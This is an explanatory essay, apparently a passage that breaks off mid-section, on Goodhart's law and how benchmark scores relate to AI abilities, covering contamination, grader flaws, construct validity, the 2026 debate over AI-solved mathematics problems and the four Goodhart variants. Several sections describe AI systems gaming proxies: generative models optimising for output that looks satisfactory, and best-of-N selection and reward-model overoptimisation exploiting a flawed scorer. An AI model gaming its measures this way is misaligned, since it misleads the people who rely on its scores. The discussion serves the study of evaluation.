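# Benchmark scores and the abilities they stand for: Goodhart's law and other ways to judge what AI produces

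## Scores, proxies and Goodhart's law

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which people use to compare AI systems. Companies that release a new model usually publish a table of its benchmark scores, and many readers take the table as a summary of what the model can do. A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target, which is the ability people care about, such as programming or usefulness to a particular business. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with its target once people or systems optimise for the measure. The law applies to benchmark scores and to counts of solved mathematical problems, a proxy that became prominent in 2026. It is one reason to judge AI output in other ways, by asking whether outsiders can verify a result, reuse it or learn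 from it.

Benchmarks also influence the field they measure. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two cases. In 1987, a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI methods could not beat simple statistical ones, which helped cause a long period of scarce funding. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and interest returned. When scores can affect funding and interest this much, developers have strong reasons to raise them by any available means.

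### From solved tasks to an ability

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, is an example of how a score is calculated. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes it as a set of 2,294 problems, each a real issue (a fault report or a request) from an open-source Python project. The model receives the issue and the project's code and proposes a change to the code. The project's own automated tests then run on the changed program, and the problem counts as solved if they pass. The score on n problems is the share solved, (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n, where gᵢ is 1 if the answer to problem i passes and 0 if it fails.

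Whatever decides each gᵢ is the grader. It may be a program, as here, or a person, or another AI model, and each kind makes its own mistakes. AI models that grade answers tend to favour long ones and ones with citations, whatever their substance, according to research that Landgrebe and Smith cite. Programs err too. In February 2026 OpenAI's evaluation team reported on 138 problems from a human-checked subset of SWE-bench and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. (The team had chosen those 138 because a strong model kept failing them, so the share in the whole subset is presumably lower.)

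A score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model during the test and determines its tools, memory and number of attempts. A model that can run its own code, read the error message and try again will usually solve more problems than the same model with a single attempt. The score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, so scores from different harnesses are not strictly comparable.

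The projects' programmers fixed the 2,294 problems long ago, so nobody needs them solved again. The score matters because people infer from it that the system can repair software in general, and so will repair theirs. As with an opinion poll, this inference is only as good as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith express the condition in terms of statistical learning theory, where the average error on a test set is a sound estimate of future error only if the test cases and the future cases come from the same distribution. They are hardly neutral, having argued in a book that human-level artificial intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they hold that human affairs never meet the condition. One can accept the condition without accepting that it is never met. How badly it fails has to be determined for each benchmark and each use.

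Contamination is a common reason that a benchmark score fails to reflect the ability it stands for. It occurs when test questions, answers or close copies of them are in a model's training data. This can happen without bad intent, because developers train language models on very large collections of text from the web, where benchmarks are also published. Landgrebe and Smith mention a check on multiple-choice tests in which researchers hid one of the wrong options and asked models to supply it. Some commercial models could do so. Knowledge of the subject would hardly help a model produce the exact wording of a wrong option, so the models had most likely seen the questions in training.

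Schools had this problem before AI developers did. Around 1970, an experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, brought in outside contractors with teaching machines to help children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose, and they taught pupils the answers to questions that would appear on the final test. They defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who described the case in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), thought that such tests may well be good indicators of school achievement as long as teachers aim at general competence. Once the contractors' pay depended on the scores, the same test stopped providing evidence of what the children had learned.

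### Three versions of the law

Goodhart's law grew out of the failure of an equation he had estimated himself. When he joined the Bank of England in 1968, economists disagreed over whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms would hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. The Bank asked him to find out. As he recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?*, his results, which the Bank published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship. The Bank then used his work as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it control the quantity of money through interest rates alone. The new system began in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". In 1972 and 1973, lending and broad money (a total that includes interest-bearing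 deposits) grew far faster than the equation predicted, and it was useless within a couple of years of his estimating it.

The same thing was happening elsewhere. Central banks had picked the monetary totals that had so far tracked national income most closely. Goodhart noticed that these relationships broke down most for the totals that central banks had chosen, though he grants in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and property boom of those years would have weakened them anyway. In Britain, the equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred, kept working well in the same period.

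In a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The memoir describes this as a jocular footnote, and the encyclopedia entry calls it a throwaway remark based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The British case behind it is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because Goodhart himself attributes much of the breakdown to the reform of 1971. That reform led banks to compete for deposits by offering ever higher interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing their loans. Interest-bearing deposits were part of broad money but not narrow money, so the reform would have disturbed broad money more even if nobody had been watching either measure. It is better to treat Goodhart's law as a well-supported warning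 than as something like a law of physics.

Goodhart does offer a mechanism. He shares its core with the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that people change their behaviour when the authorities change the rules, so patterns from the old regime are a poor guide to the new one. Goodhart adds that the authorities also have an interest in the number. Once they have announced a target, they want to show that they have met it, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others. This point applies easily to AI, where the company that trains a model often also runs the test and publishes the result.

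Campbell had reached a similar conclusion independently and probably earlier. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference, and some of his formulations date from 1969. He argued that the more people use a social indicator, such as a crime rate or test score, to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart did not make this last claim. Campbell's example is the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police department solves. Under pressure to raise it, some departments failed to record complaints until they had solved them, which made the rate misleading. Worse, the pressure corrupted the justice process, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries,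 some of which he had probably not committed.

Campbell, who called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, compared vote counts with the census in Chicago. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote count. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census. On this view, how much depends on a number is a better guide to whether it can be trusted than the safeguards around it.

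The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. She adapted it from Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), which states the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. This can happen without anyone cheating or learning less, because the measure stops being useful when too many people reach it. The same happens to a benchmark when every leading system scores close to 100%.

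Goodhart regards Strathern's sentence as a restatement of his idea, but the two support different conclusions. His concerns the relationship between two quantities, money and national income, and what happens to it when a government uses one to control the other. He also qualifies his claim with "tend to". In Campbell's version, corruption increases as a measure is used more. Strathern's applies to every measure, without qualification. Someone who takes her wording literally must dismiss a benchmark as soon as a developer trains with it in mind. That is too strong, since a system can improve at a test by improving at the ability it tests. Goodhart's wording implies only that an old correlation between the score and real ability is no longer safe to assume and has to be checked again. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later sorted such breakdowns into four kinds, which differ in important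 ways.

*Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, a study of British government accounts by Hood and Piotrowska, distinguishes the true value of a quantity from its reported value. The two are likely to agree when nothing is at stake, but a gap opens between them once there is a reward for a high or a low figure. If R is the reported value, V the true value and b the gap, then R = V + b, and a change in R is the change in V plus the change in b. An observer who sees only R cannot separate these two changes, so figures from before and after the reward are not comparable. Even a measure that was tied to rewards from the start will mislead when the rewards grow. The gap can arise without fraud, through what Hood and Piotrowska call gaming, a term they reserve for conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without plainly breaking it or making numbers up. Much of what raises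 benchmark scores probably fits that description.

### A wrong measurement and a wrong target

Whether a score measures an ability accurately is a separate question from whether that ability is the one that matters. People who argue about benchmarks often confuse the two.

An old story about Soviet industry shows the difference. Campbell reports that factories with targets by weight made only their heaviest products, and Hood and Piotrowska recall a famous, perhaps apocryphal, cartoon of the 1950s in which a nail factory fulfils its annual plan with one enormous nail. The nail weighs what the factory claims, so the measurement is accurate. But the planners wanted nails that people could use, and better scales would not have helped. In Texarkana, by contrast, the schools did want what the test was meant to measure. Coaching had made the scores inaccurate, and a fresh set of questions would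 have fixed much of the problem.

An AI benchmark can measure an ability badly, or it can measure the wrong ability for the purpose, and the remedies differ. Contaminated questions need to be replaced, and a grader that rejects working programs needs repair. But a benchmark of short, self-contained programming tasks may have neither defect and still be of little help to a firm whose programmers spend most of their time working out what their colleagues need. Better grading will not change that, so the firm should look for a different test.

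Vague words make it easier to slide from a score to a claim about ability. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) points out that "intelligence" covers learning, planning, reasoning, efficiency and more, and that people who reach opposite verdicts on the same systems are often judging different abilities. He suggests that the debate would be clearer if each had its own word. "Understanding" is just as vague. It can mean that a system performs well, that it has the right internal processes, or that its words connect with perception and action in the world. A high score is direct evidence of good performance but at most indirect evidence of the other two. Abilities that tend to occur together in people also don't reliably do so in AI systems. Nguyen observes that these systems can solve research-level mathematics problems and yet get trivial arithmetic wrong, for instance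 by claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. An examiner can assume that a person who solves hard problems can also solve easy ones, but that assumption is unsafe with a machine.

In mathematics, programs called proof assistants come close to settling whether a proof is correct. They check every step of a proof written in a formal language, a notation so strict that it leaves no gaps for the reader to fill. When Lean, a widely used proof assistant, accepts a proof, there is very little doubt that the conclusion follows. Most mathematicians write in ordinary prose and symbols, which Lean cannot check, so researchers have worked on autoformalisation, the machine translation of such writing into a formal language.

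If the translation into Lean changes the claim, for example by dropping a condition, then Lean has correctly checked a different theorem. This is a measurement error, and a mathematician can find it by comparing the formal statement with the original wording. But a theorem can also be true, faithfully translated and fully checked, and still be of no interest or use to any mathematician. Lean cannot detect this because it only checks whether the proof is correct.

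## Stating what a score is meant to show

A score can be accurate and still measure the wrong ability, so the first step in reading one is to write down which ability it is meant to show, preferably before looking at the number. Someone who already knows that a system got 90% on a set of school mathematics questions can call the ability arithmetic, mathematics or reasoning, and the score will seem to support any of them. But a claim about reasoning needs far more evidence than a claim about school arithmetic.

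### Construct validity as a procedure

Psychologists faced this problem early because they measure things, such as personality traits, that nobody can observe directly. They ask about a test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability or trait its makers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) takes the idea from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and applies it to AI, where the ability might be the mathematics needed to file taxes or price insurance.

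To establish construct validity, a test maker first defines the ability, including its parts and what lies outside it, and then draws tasks from the whole range the definition covers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a benchmark made of AIME questions would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers, where such models struggle.

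After that, the test maker checks the scores against other signs of the ability. The scores should agree with results on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less with results on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Ideally, they also predict how the system will perform in actual use.

Many benchmarks are meant to measure mathematical reasoning, and Kearns suggests that combining them should give a better estimate than any single one, even if each has flaws. Combining them helps only to the extent that their flaws are independent. If a model's training data contained the questions from all of them, averaging the scores will not remove the resulting error.

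Discriminant validity is especially hard to show for language models. The usual method comes from the study of human intelligence and treats each score as S = wA + e, where A is a hidden ability common to several tests, w is how strongly this test depends on A, and e is error. Researchers estimate A from how scores on different tests correlate. Kearns finds that when they do this with language models, the A they recover mostly reflects model size, because larger models do better at almost everything. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks may therefore correlate only because both rise with model size. Kearns proposes a model that accounts for size separately, and he reports that it predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than existing methods based on size trends. A rougher check is whether the mathematics scores still correlate among models of similar size.

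### What 445 benchmarks left out

Bean and colleagues studied how much of this work benchmark makers do. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered the same set of questions about each.

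Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases the makers took all their questions from data that happened to be at hand, and in another 27.0% they took some. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters because on 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 80% will often score four points too high or too low by chance. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what they claimed, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities.

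These figures may not describe the benchmarks in today's release tables, because the review stopped at 2024 and excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The coding also required judgement, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single percentage. The team reviewed 46 of the papers twice, and agreement between the two readings, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

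The review ends with eight recommendations, which Bean and colleagues also offer as a checklist for judging existing benchmarks. One of the more useful is to study the errors models make. A benchmark is probably measuring mathematics if models fail because they cannot do the mathematics, but it is partly measuring something else if they fail because they put the answer in the wrong format. About a fifth of the benchmarks reviewed required some kind of structured format.

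Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Its makers say it probes informal reasoning and that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would measure these two abilities separately. They would also reword some questions and keep others secret, because models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which probably indicates contamination. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but that people who use it to measure logical reasoning need to justify that use more clearly.

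### From solved problems to five stages

Mathematicians have recently had to define their own target in the same way, because AI companies now cite solved problems as evidence of progress. Fields Medalist Terence Tao discussed this in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, and followed it in August with an essay, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026). In the essay, he sets aside the dispute over how capable AI will become. He asks readers to suppose that it will soon handle a reasonable share of research mathematics, and then asks what mathematicians want.

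Tao begins with the obvious answer, which is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. This rewards wrong solutions. Mathematicians with a public email address receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem connected with prime numbers. So Tao adds that someone must verify the solutions, which proof assistants and autoformalisation have made faster. But an AI system could then produce a long proof that passes every check and that nobody understands, including the person who prompted the system. Something close to this already happens with an online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them. Several people who submitted proofs have said that they are not qualified to check them.

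Tao therefore adds clear communication. Current AI systems write fluently but often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new idea. He expects them to improve, but warns that too much polish causes other problems. Even a readable proof contributes little unless other mathematicians digest it, which means understanding it and using it in their own work. Authors cannot do that for their readers, whatever tools they have. The last stage is canonicalisation, in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof", and put it in textbooks. He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. He points out that AI systems depend on it too, since they learned mathematics from theories that people had already put in this form.

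The single goal has become a chain of five stages: proof generation, verification, exposition, digestion and canonicalisation. A count of solved problems covers only the first stage, or the first two if someone has checked the proofs. Tao expects a pile-up wherever AI speeds up one stage more than the next. Suppose AI systems produce 100 correct proofs a month in a field whose specialists can digest 20. Each month the count rises by 100, the number of proofs that people can build on rises by 20, and the backlog grows by 80.

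### Why the count used to work

Tao thinks it was reasonable for mathematicians to care so much about solved problems, because progress on one goal of mathematics used to be decent evidence of progress on the others. Solving a hard problem often required a new technique. Other researchers then took up the technique, students learned it, textbooks followed, and the theory sometimes turned out to have uses elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore leave the other goals unstated. Tao cites Strathern's version of Goodhart's law to explain how this can end when people push very hard on one goal and make progress on it without making progress on the rest.

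He gives two reasons to expect this from AI. The technical reason is that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory instead of for the property the output should indicate, which makes it unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and its target. The economic reason is that the AI industry has a financial interest in achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote, such as solved problems.

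Tao's technical argument fits proofs in ordinary prose, which can look right and be wrong. It fits less well when Lean has checked the proof, because the proof is then actually correct. A simpler explanation covers those cases. Until recently, nobody could solve a hard problem without learning a good deal about it, so a solution implied that at least one person understood something new. A correct solution from an AI system does not imply this. That difference seems to support Tao's conclusion better than his technical argument does.

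Tao bases his account of the past on a typical sequence of events, not on data, and the goals did sometimes separate before AI. One of the best examples comes from an essay he quotes by the American geometer William Thurston.

### Thurston on progress

Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He chose this question because asking how they prove theorems would assume that progress consists of theorems. Mathematicians, he wrote, are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota". He mentioned the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken's proof relied on a massive computer calculation and caused controversy. Thurston thought that few people seriously doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to understand why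 it was true and the calculation did not help them do so.

Early in his career Thurston worked on foliations, a topic in geometry, and quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and graduate students had stopped choosing it. Colleagues told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Thurston believed that interesting questions remained. He blamed his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and a system of rewards in which other mathematicians needed theorems of their own to prove. He had thought people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject themselves. Judged by a count of theorems, the field would have seemed to be doing very well while it was losing the people who could use them.

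No AI was involved, and the person who proved the theorems understood them very well. The episode suggests that digestion can fail even when an expert handles both the proof and the exposition. When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to communicate his actual thinking in talks and in course notes sent to a mailing list of about 1,200 people.

Thurston's essay was also a defence against Jaffe and Quinn, according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026). They had criticised speculative mathematics and used some of his work as an example, describing it as a grand insight without a fully published proof. In their reply, *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn called him "a mathematician of extraordinary power" who should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. In *As Thurston Says*, Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor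 object more broadly to drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, because surveys and testimony show that mathematicians disagree about their practice and change their minds. The foliations story is therefore more useful than the slogan about quotas, since it describes a particular case in which new theorems did not bring a matching gain in understanding.

### The declaration of September 2026

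On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, the effort took 88 hours and involved thousands of AI agents. Three days later Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had recently appeared in an OpenAI promotional video.

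The signatories describe problem solving as "only a tool and proxy" for their primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. They object to companies using such problems as a benchmark and rushing to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited the earlier work behind them.

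The declaration begins by granting that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, and it accepts that AI could speed up genuine understanding. It takes no position on whether an AI system understands its own proofs. Anyone who cites it as evidence that AI capabilities are exaggerated has misread it, because it does not claim that AI is bad at mathematics.

Their complaint is closer to Campbell's than to Goodhart's, because it concerns harm to the process behind the measure. They fear that a race for solutions will damage the way mathematicians train students and develop ideas. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), another Fields Medallist, gives an example of what is at stake. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He began by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27,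 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6. He found that the same procedure on nth powers always ends in a constant, n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, which is 6 for cubes). He never got near a proof, so his effort would add nothing to a count of solved problems, but he later understood polynomials much better for having tried.

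Gowers nevertheless declined to sign. He sees a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who want understanding and value problems as a way to get it. He thinks both are legitimate, and did not want to suggest to many of his colleagues, or to himself, that their temperament was wrong. For mathematicians near the problem-solving end, a solution is much closer to being the target itself.

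Other mathematicians have mixed opinions too. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 of them at the July congress, an informal sample, and includes the view that mathematics has many goals, only some of which concern open problems. Opinions don't divide neatly between universities and companies, either. At a symposium that spring, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that people may soon outsource thinking but cannot outsource understanding, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026).

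### Replies to the declaration

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the medallists' objections to seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that if discovering what is true has value whether or not people can understand it, then machines that find and confirm useful truths should be welcome. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, so in his view a formally verified machine proof is another tool for them to use.

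This argument is good for some purposes. An engineer can use an inequality without knowing why it holds, so verification may be enough for them. But someone still has to know that the result exists, what exactly it states and where it applies. Thurston thought that theorems are wasted if nobody else learns them. Nguyen's point limits the declaration's claim but doesn't refute it, because the number of stages a result must pass through depends on who wants it and what they want it for.

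Timothy Nguyen also appeals to history. Mathematicians adopted symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proof, and they accept the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. Finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody mourns it now that satellites do the work. The mathematical precedents count against the idea that a proof is worthless unless one person can hold all of it in mind. The longitude example is weaker because sailors wanted to know where they were, and a satellite receiver gives them that, but it is disputed whether mathematicians want only the answer. Earlier tools also left people much of the work of finding the argument, so their history is limited evidence about systems that do the whole job.

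The companies could also reply that an AI laboratory testing a model on open problems may not care about the progress of mathematics. It may only want to know whether the model can do things that experts have failed to do, and a correct solution is nearly direct evidence of that. Nguyen comes close to this argument when he writes that it would itself be a discovery if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines. The argument seems right as far as measurement goes. The laboratory needs generation and verification and can ignore the later stages, though it should still say what it means by difficulty. A problem may have stayed open because it needed a deep idea, because it needed a very large search, or because few people had tried it. Even a sound measurement can do harm if the race for solutions discourages students or floods referees with proofs.

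M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich and the other contributor to *Two responses*, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they are too lenient on their own profession. He writes that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing it. His criticism supports Tao's analysis in one respect, because it implies the profession was already using a proxy and had stopped noticing. It also means that changing company behaviour alone would not fix the problem.

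In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, accepts that producing mathematics will depend less and less on human understanding, but argues that human understanding can still deepen. He thinks it could plausibly stall if academic institutions do not adapt, though he does not expect this to happen. In his view, the old link between solutions and understanding may well break, and whether understanding then suffers depends on what universities choose to support.

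### Where the problems come from

Tao's five stages all begin with a claim that somebody has already thought of. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, asks where the claim and its concepts came from. He does not present this as a rival to Tao's scheme.

Gangloff describes four modes of invention but does not claim that the list is complete. In the reflexive mode, mathematicians turn an existing practice into an object of study. Alan Turing did this in 1936 when he developed the Turing machine, a mathematical definition of a clerk mechanically following a rulebook.

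The analogical mode consists of borrowing a structure from science. Gangloff's main example concerns Bernoulli shifts, which are endless sequences of independent random trials such as coin tosses. In the 1950s nobody had a general way to tell whether two of them had the same underlying structure. Kolmogorov and Sinai adapted entropy from physics to the problem. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 1 for a fair coin and 2 for a fair four-sided die, so the two sequences have different structures. Ornstein proved in 1970 that two Bernoulli shifts have the same structure exactly when their entropies are equal.

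Problem-driven invention produces concepts as a by-product of work on a particular question. Gangloff separates the search for an example or counterexample from the creation of a new theory, such as the one Galois built to explain why some equations can't be solved by a formula. The remaining mode connects distant fields. In work on knots published in 2021, a machine-learning model found a strong correlation between quantities from two areas of mathematics, but a person had to construct the theorem that explained it. Gangloff also distinguishes conjectures people reach by noticing a pattern from those they adopt because the conjecture, if true, would give them something else they want.

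He argues that these abilities probably do not substitute for one another, so strength in one is weak evidence of strength in the others. He thinks current AI systems recombine known moves and search well among objects of a kind someone has already specified, but cannot invent a new kind. He therefore wants evaluators to report results separately for each mode instead of one score for mathematical ability.

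Gangloff's claim about what AI cannot do is a conjecture from the pattern of results so far, and he calls it a bet that could lose. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports Gowers's observation that the most celebrated results from language models are almost all counterexamples. This fits Gangloff's claim, although Gowers adds that the models can also prove difficult statements. The claim will be hard to test decisively because, by Gangloff's own account, people recognise a new concept only in retrospect, when it proves short and widely useful.

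The recommendation to separate the scores doesn't depend on that bet. A benchmark of open problems supplies the questions, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the system can find questions worth asking. Such a benchmark can support the claim that a system solves research problems people have already stated, but the claim that it does mathematical research would need other evidence.

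## The four ways a measure and its target come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a score can stop tracking its target. A repair that works for one may do nothing for another. In the regressional form, the score contains noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores is partly picking good luck. In the extremal form, people push the score beyond the range in which it tracked the target. In the causal form, someone raises the score by changing something that doesn't affect the target. In the adversarial form, an agent with its own goal exploits the score.

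Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal, so accepts whatever scores above some threshold. This selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal forms. The causal form also requires the regulator to change something in the system, and the adversarial form requires a second agent. The forms often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that these forms do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

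### Regressional: luck in the top scores

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. The same happens when a company picks the top model on a leaderboard, because the model's rank probably reflects both ability and luck in which questions were on the test.

If ability and error both follow normal distributions, one can calculate how much of a lead to believe. Let V be a model's true ability, with mean μ across models, and let the score be M = V + E, where E is an error with mean zero that is independent of V. The aim is to find E[V | M = m], the expected ability of a model that scored m. Take a constant k and consider the remainder V − kM. Its covariance with M is var V − k(var V + var E), which is zero when k = var V / (var V + var E). For jointly normal variables, zero covariance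 means independence, so the score then carries no information about the remainder, whose expected value stays at μ − kμ. Adding back km gives

E[V | M = m] = μ + (var V / (var V + var E)) × (m − μ).

If true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points and errors have a standard deviation of 3, then k = 25/34, or about 0.74. A model that scores 15 points above the mean then has an expected ability about 11 points above it.

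Leaderboard scores are most misleading when models are close in ability. As developers catch up with one another, the true differences between models shrink, while the error from a fixed set of questions stays the same. If the spread in ability is 2 points and the error is unchanged, k falls to 4/13, and a model that scores 6 points above the mean has an expected true ability less than 2 points above it. If two models on that leaderboard score 2 points apart, the expected true difference is 0.6 points, and the higher scorer has only about a 60% chance of being better.

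This can happen without anyone cheating. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) describes the same problem in scientific reviewing, where improvements get smaller as a field matures. In the paper's model, if reviewers never verify claims and judge only by surface signs, the correlation between their scores and a paper's true value is 1/√(1 + r), where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true values. With the numbers above, the correlation drops from 0.86 to 0.55 when the true spread shrinks from 5 to 2, even though the reviewers are as honest and careful as before.

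Noise also wastes computing power in best-of-N selection, in which a system produces N answers and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proves that, for normally distributed variables, a scorer whose ratings have correlation ρ with true quality obtains a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect scorer would obtain from the same N answers. To match the perfect scorer, it needs roughly N to the power 1/ρ² answers, or 65,536 when ρ = 0.5 and N = 16. But the formula holds only for very large N, and at such small values of N the paper's simulations needed up to 24 times fewer answers than it predicts.

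An evaluator can recognise regressional error by testing the leading models again on fresh questions of the same kind. On average, their scores should fall towards the mean in proportion to their original leads, and the errors should show no pattern. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat because Bayes' rule, like the formula here, gives the amount by which to discount a high score. Discounting every score by the same factor corrects the estimated leads but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help anyone choose a better model. To choose better, the evaluator needs more independent questions. Four times as many would halve the error in the second example, and the model 6 points ahead would then have an expected lead of about 3.8.

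Regressional error cannot explain a target that gets worse as the score rises. Since k is positive, a higher score always means a higher expected ability, however noisy the test. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this fact in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to argue that their experiments, where quality fell, must have involved some other form of Goodhart's law.

### Extremal: beyond the familiar range

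In the extremal form, people learn how a score relates to its target from ordinary cases, but the relationship may not hold in the unusual cases that heavy selection produces. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons. People may have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line to the start of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when wind too strong for a wind gauge makes it read low. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal error to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal error is harder to anticipate because the relationship can change sharply.

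The standard AI example involves a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Developers use it to train a language model or to select among that model's answers. If longer answers were better throughout the training examples, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher, even at lengths where people would stop reading.

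*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of a scorer that looks sound in ordinary use but fails under heavy selection. A system answers a prompt with A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the scorer rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it rewards an irrelevant feature of C. Scores still correlate positively with quality among ordinary answers because C is so rare. Best-of-N selection generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Expected quality is 0.74 with one answer and rises to 0.84 with four, because A usually turns up and beats B. With 100 answers, C turns up 87% of the time and always beats the others, so expected quality drops to 0.47 even though the scorer has not changed.

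### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers had often seen this pattern, but according to Gao and colleagues nobody had measured it carefully, because human judgements cost too much. In their experiment at OpenAI, they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true quality. This gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those judgements. They then used the smaller models as proxies, to select answers or to train a language model, and tracked the gold score.

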